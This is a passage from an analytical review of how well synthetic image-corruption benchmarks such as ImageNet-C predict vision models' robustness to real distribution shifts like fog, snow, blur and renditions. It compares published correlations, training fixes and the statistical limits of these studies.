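Measured robustness also depends on the choice of clean test set. A model trained on web images may do poorly on ImageNet because images in ImageNet's style are less common in its training data. The curve then predicts too low an accuracy for the model on other test sets, which makes it look more robust than it is.

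### Little transfer across 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them trained or designed for robustness, under 213 conditions. They compared each model's effective robustness to synthetic corruptions with its effective robustness on several test sets of unedited pictures. The table gives the correlations, excluding the standard models.

| Unedited test pictures | Correlation with average corruption robustness |
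|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (collected again by ImageNet's procedure) | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and places) | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.02 |
| Single frames from ImageNet-Vid videos | 0.60 |
| Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.50 |
| Worst of about 20 similar ImageNet-Vid frames | 0.65 |
| Worst of about 20 similar YouTube frames | 0.52 |

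They conclude that robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predicts robustness to natural ones. That conclusion fits the first three test sets but is too negative for the video frames.

The average also hides correlations with opposite signs. For the worst frames from ImageNet-Vid, the correlation is 0.80 for JPEG compression and −0.64 for fog. Adversarially trained models probably explain much of this difference. They are unusually stable between similar frames, but less robust than ordinary models to reduced contrast, which is one effect of fog. With fewer such models in the study, both correlations might be much closer to zero.

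A high correlation between accuracy under synthetic corruptions and accuracy on real video doesn't show that improving one will improve the other. Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations of about 0.95 between accuracy on video frames and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness and saturation. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 after adjusting for clean accuracy. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1 point under saturation changes, compared with 12 points for an ordinary model, but on the worst video frames it fell by 18 points, nearly as much as the ordinary model's 19.

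DeepAugment combined with AugMix shows the same pattern on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, although their clean accuracy was almost equal (75.8% and 76.1%). Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.8 to −0.1 points.

Training on synthetic corruptions did sometimes improve accuracy on real images. On single YouTube frames, training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. YouTube compresses its videos, which might explain the benefit of JPEG training, but Taori and colleagues do not establish the cause. They found no consistent benefit across their test sets. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped on several of them, and even that did not help some models.

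On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy explains nearly all the differences between standard models ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00), and most other models are within about a point of the curve. This leaves very little for a corruption score to predict, so a low correlation is unsurprising.

Also, none of these test sets was collected to show fog, snow, blur or darkness. The study is strong evidence that a good ImageNet-C score doesn't mean a model is robust to unfamiliar pictures in general, but much weaker evidence about whether performance in synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog.

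### Real blur, paintings and shop fronts

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that robustness to synthetic corruptions doesn't transfer to real images. They searched Flickr for ImageNet category names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. They also built three other test sets: ImageNet-R, with 30,000 renditions of objects, such as paintings, toys and embroideries; DeepFashion Remixed, with clothes photographed at different sizes and angles; and StreetView StoreFronts, with shop fronts from different years, cameras and countries.

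*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) summarises which kinds of method helped on which test set:

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Clothes | Shop fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | yes | yes | yes | no | not tested |
| Self-attention | yes | yes | no | no | not tested |
| Varied data augmentation | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pretraining on more data | yes | yes | no | no | not tested |

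(Self-attention layers let a network relate distant parts of a picture.)

Some methods that reduce error on synthetic corruptions clearly also reduce it on unedited pictures. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blur, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix had the lowest error on both. Clean accuracy cannot explain the combination's result, because this training leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. The combination also lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, and again clean accuracy cannot explain the gain, since error on ordinary pictures of the same categories went from 7.9% to 8.0%.

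Error rates for shop fronts in France were roughly double those in North America, and no augmentation method helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that some methods help when texture and fine detail change, but not when the content of the scene changes. This agrees fairly well with the results of Taori and colleagues, who added the DeepAugment models and ImageNet-R to their own study. They measured an effective robustness of about 10 points on ImageNet-R for the ResNet-50 trained with both methods, but found no benefit from DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

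The blur test covers only one family of corruptions, with about ten photographs per category. The photographs have no sharp versions, so the test cannot measure how much the blur reduced accuracy. Because people chose to upload these photographs, the objects in them may be easier to recognise than those in the discarded frames of a moving camera. The 1,000 blurry photographs also provide no evidence about snow or sensor noise, though *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* treats the result as support for ImageNet-C as a whole.

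The same training methods have done less well in other tests. In Baek and colleagues' experiment with photographs of a screen, additional training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C but slightly lowered it on the real photographs. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) studied models that find matching parts of two different objects, such as the left ears of two cats. The same two training methods scored highest on both synthetic corruptions and naturally degraded photographs. However, the best one scored only 64.5 on the real photographs, compared with 62.8 for ordinary training. Five of the eight methods, including AugMix used alone, at 61.0, did worse than ordinary training on these photographs.

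### Choosing corruptions to match natural shifts

If some corruptions predict natural shifts better than others, a benchmark could contain only the useful ones. Laugros and colleagues tried this by repeating their test of random benchmarks, varying the number of corruption categories and the number of corruptions in each. The table shows the average correlation between the 21 models' accuracy losses on these benchmarks and their losses on the five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

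| Categories | Corruptions per category | Total corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Benchmarks with six corruptions from six categories predicted performance under natural shifts better than those with six from two categories, and adding more corruptions per category helped a little. Laugros and colleagues then chose the 18-corruption benchmark with the least overlap within each category and named it ImageNet-Syn2Nat. Its average correlation with the five natural test sets was 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C.

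ImageNet-Syn2Nat correlated more strongly than ImageNet-C with ImageNet-R (0.691 versus 0.565), but less strongly with ImageNetV2 (0.794 versus 0.857). Laugros and colleagues have no explanation for the ImageNetV2 exception.

An average gain of 0.046 is also small for a study of 21 models. If the models were independent, a single correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87, but they include an ordinary ResNet-50 and seven modified versions of it. The researchers also derived their rules for building benchmarks from the same models and test sets they then used to compare ImageNet-Syn2Nat with ImageNet-C. It is still sensible to cover many kinds of corruption, but showing that this particular selection predicts better would require new models and new test sets.

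The five test sets again contain drawings, renditions and odd viewpoints, but hardly any bad weather. Someone developing a car camera would learn more from a comparison with real fog and snow.

### Corrupted Cityscapes and real bad weather

Agnihotri and colleagues made that comparison for semantic segmentation. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of pictures taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany. For the synthetic test, they applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes validation pictures. For the real test, they used ACDC, a collection of street scenes photographed in fog, rain and snow, and at night. They list 26 combinations of segmentation method and underlying network for Cityscapes, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

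The table shows how strongly the models' mIoU scores on the two tests correlate. The last column converts each correlation $r$ into the share of model pairs that would rank in the same order on both tests, $\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$. Guessing would give 50%. The percentages are approximate because the formula assumes normally distributed scores.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
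|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 | 59% |

The average synthetic score is fairly good at predicting how models rank overall in bad weather, though it would put about one pair of models in four in the wrong order. The synthetic fog score predicts rankings in real fog only slightly better than guessing.

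The correlation for night is low (0.270) because ImageNet-C's brightness function only makes pictures lighter, while real night makes them darker. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how well simulated darkness would work.

Visual resemblance does not explain the correlations for frost, fog and snow. Synthetic fog predicts real fog no better than synthetic frost does, even though ImageNet-C's frost covers parts of the picture with sharp ice crystals, which look nothing like fog. Synthetic snow has the highest correlation in the table, although Agnihotri and colleagues point out that it looks different from real snow.

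Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that models may respond in moderately similar ways to synthetic frost and real fog. It is also possible that frost is a hard test that separates strong networks from weak ones, and that strong networks also do better in fog. The existing results could help decide between these explanations. If scores on synthetic frost predict performance at night and in rain as well as they predict performance in fog, they probably measure the general quality of a network.

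*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, found that some of its corruptions ranked models similarly, but kept them separate because the models might fail for different reasons. Similar rankings on frost and fog are therefore no reason to expect that training on frost will help in fog.

The difference between frost and fog may also be partly chance. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.40 to 0.85 for frost. But six of them are different sizes of one network, so the real uncertainty is greater.

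### Does this make field data unnecessary?

The evidence does not support giving up field data, although Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that "we do not need to go into the wild" to capture pictures with distribution shifts. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study by the same research group with 76 segmentation models, repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy.

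The most serious is that the study did not control for clean accuracy. A 2023 network will usually beat a 2015 network on clean streets, corrupted streets and real snow, and this alone produces a positive correlation. The *partial correlation* shows what would remain. If $S$ is the synthetic score, $R$ the real one and $C$ the clean one,

$$r_{SR\cdot C}=\frac{r_{SR}-r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}$$

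If clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two scores, the partial correlation is $(0.759-0.36)/0.64$, or 0.62, and the corruption test adds a lot of information. If both correlations are 0.85 instead, the partial correlation is only 0.13, and a developer could rank the models almost as well from clean images alone. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports "some correlation" between clean and worst-case corrupted performance on another dataset, but that doesn't establish how much the corruption test adds. Correlating clean Cityscapes scores with ACDC scores would settle the question.

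The two tests also use different pictures. ACDC shows regions and scenes similar to those in Cityscapes, but the Cityscapes pictures are not clear-weather versions of the ACDC ones. A model may therefore do badly on ACDC because of an unfamiliar road or camera. These differences could lower the correlation by adding errors unrelated to weather, or raise it if the same networks cope well with both new places and corruptions. Testing the models on clear-weather pictures of the ACDC streets would separate the effect of weather from that of place.

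All the synthetic results come from severity 3, and Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that other severities would be worth testing. Models may score almost the same under a mild corruption, which lowers the correlation between those scores and any others, so fog might have predicted better at a higher severity. ACDC also contains only four conditions, so it cannot be used to validate noise or compression scores.

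Even a perfect correlation would show only that synthetic scores rank models in the same order as scores on real images. The study did not test whether training on synthetic corruptions improves performance on ACDC, and it did not compare how much performance models lose on synthetic and real images. Its results for fog and night are a good argument for collecting real images in those conditions. A team choosing among 50 networks could reasonably use corruption scores to reduce the list to five, then test those five on real footage.

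### Rankings and fixes in driving videos

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for models that answer questions about videos. Its synthetic set applies 12 corruptions to driving and everyday videos, including rain, snow, night and fog for the driving scenes. Its real set has 572 driving clips filmed in those four conditions, with three multiple-choice questions each. The researchers tested 23 models with public weights on both sets.

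MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 in synthetic rain, snow, night and fog, but lost to it in the real versions of all four. Averaged over the three question levels, its lead in the synthetic conditions was between 2.2 and 3.7 points for rain, snow and night, and 0.5 points for fog. This is only one of 253 possible pairs among the 23 models, so it shows that reversals occur but not how common they are.

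Something other than the weather may have caused this reversal. MiniCPM-V 4.5 leads by 2.2 points on the clean videos and by 2.3 points over all 12 synthetic corruptions of them, so corruption hardly changed the gap between the two models. The real clips come from other sources and have different questions, written or revised by people, and Cosmos-Reason2 may be better at those scenes and questions. Results on similar clips in clear weather would help test this.

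The synthetic test ranks the 23 models almost exactly as clean videos do, so it adds very little information for choosing between them. Every model lost between 7.8 and 11.4 percentage points on corrupted videos, while accuracy on those videos ranged from 54.9% to 80.3%. The correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy, calculated from the published results, is 0.99.

When He and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the synthetic set, its accuracy on the real clips rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. In a second method, the model received only the corrupted video and learned from the predictions it made with access to the clean version. This raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.4% when the model reasoned before answering.

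These gains are good evidence that training on synthetic data can help with real bad-weather footage. They could come from training on corrupted video or from training on this style of question, since both sets include three questions of increasing difficulty about each clip. Training on the clean versions with the same questions would show how much the corruptions contribute. Either way, ranking and transfer need separate tests, because a synthetic set may be useful for training even if it ranks some models wrongly.

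### How large will the loss be?

There is much less evidence about the size of the loss, partly because real foggy pictures rarely have clear versions for comparison. Researchers can measure raw accuracy without clear versions, but in GRAPE-Bench it also differed between synthetic and real conditions. Qwen3.5-9B answered about 70% of questions correctly in the synthetic driving conditions, compared with 77% in the real ones before the extra training. The difference could come from the strength of the simulated weather, the scenes or the questions.

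*Failure or Drift?* (2026) deliberately avoids predicting real performance from synthetic scores. It studies monocular SLAM, in which a program tracks a single moving camera while mapping its surroundings. An error in one frame carries into later position estimates and the map, so a small difference between synthetic and real blur can grow into a large difference in the estimated path. The study therefore compares how methods fail and rank under the two kinds of corruption, without assuming that their errors will be equally large.

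A benchmark needs at least realistic severities for its performance losses to predict those in real conditions. *CrowdCC* measures two appearance statistics for rain and two for snow in real photographs, and requires each synthetic severity to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This keeps the simulated weather within a plausible range, but the paper states that it does not test whether model rankings carry over to real conditions. It also does not test whether losses carry over, because two images can match on these statistics and still hide different people.

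One direct test would be to photograph the same streets in clear air and in fog of known visibility, simulate that fog on the clear photographs, and compare how much accuracy drops in the real and simulated fog. Parked cars and buildings would have the same labels in both sets of photographs, but moving traffic would not. The result would apply only to fog of that thickness and a similar camera. Predicting the average loss of accuracy over a winter would also require knowing how often each condition occurs, which ImageNet-C doesn't account for because it weights all corruptions equally.

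### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure alone can turn a strong correlation into almost none. Laugros and colleagues and Taori and colleagues both compared corruption robustness with robustness on the same natural test sets:

| Natural test set | Correlation in Laugros and colleagues | Correlation in Taori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.06 |
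| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.02 |

Laugros and colleagues measured the plain loss of accuracy, while Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which counts only accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Laugros and colleagues say their models have comparable clean accuracy, but for models of the same kinds, Taori and colleagues report figures from 62%, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, to 84%, for a large network pretrained on Instagram images. Differences in clean accuracy could therefore account for much of the higher correlation that Laugros and colleagues found, though the two studies also used different models and somewhat different corruptions.

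The plain correlation is useful for choosing a model, since it doesn't matter to the user whether accuracy in fog comes from general quality or from special robustness. It is worth checking, though, whether clean accuracy, which is easier to measure, predicts just as well. Effective robustness is more relevant for developing a training method because it shows whether the method improves robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

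The correlation also depends on the range of models tested. A study that includes both a 2015 network and a 2023 one will report a higher correlation than a study of five recent networks with similar accuracy, because the older network is easy to rank below the newer one. Buyers mostly choose between close competitors, for which the published correlations are too optimistic. The kind of model matters as well. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 with corruption robustness across their models, but 0.76 among those that used robustness methods other than adversarial training.

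Results on fixes disagree mostly because the types of natural shift differ. Training on varied distortions helped with real blur and with paintings, which change texture and fine detail, but did little for French shop fronts, which change the objects themselves. Such training should therefore help a developer more with a blurry lens than with launching a product in another country.

The task may matter too, although no study has compared tasks directly. A classifier assigns one label to the whole picture, often based on a large object near the camera. A segmentation model must also label the far end of the street, where real fog removes far more contrast than ImageNet-C's cloud pattern does. This could be why synthetic fog predicted the ACDC results so poorly. Kar and colleagues' depth-based fog would be a good test of this, and Agnihotri and colleagues plan to add Kar's 3D corruptions to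 their comparison. If fog that thickens with distance predicts the ACDC fog results much better than 0.349, it will be the first direct evidence that basing corruptions on physics improves a benchmark's predictions about real weather.
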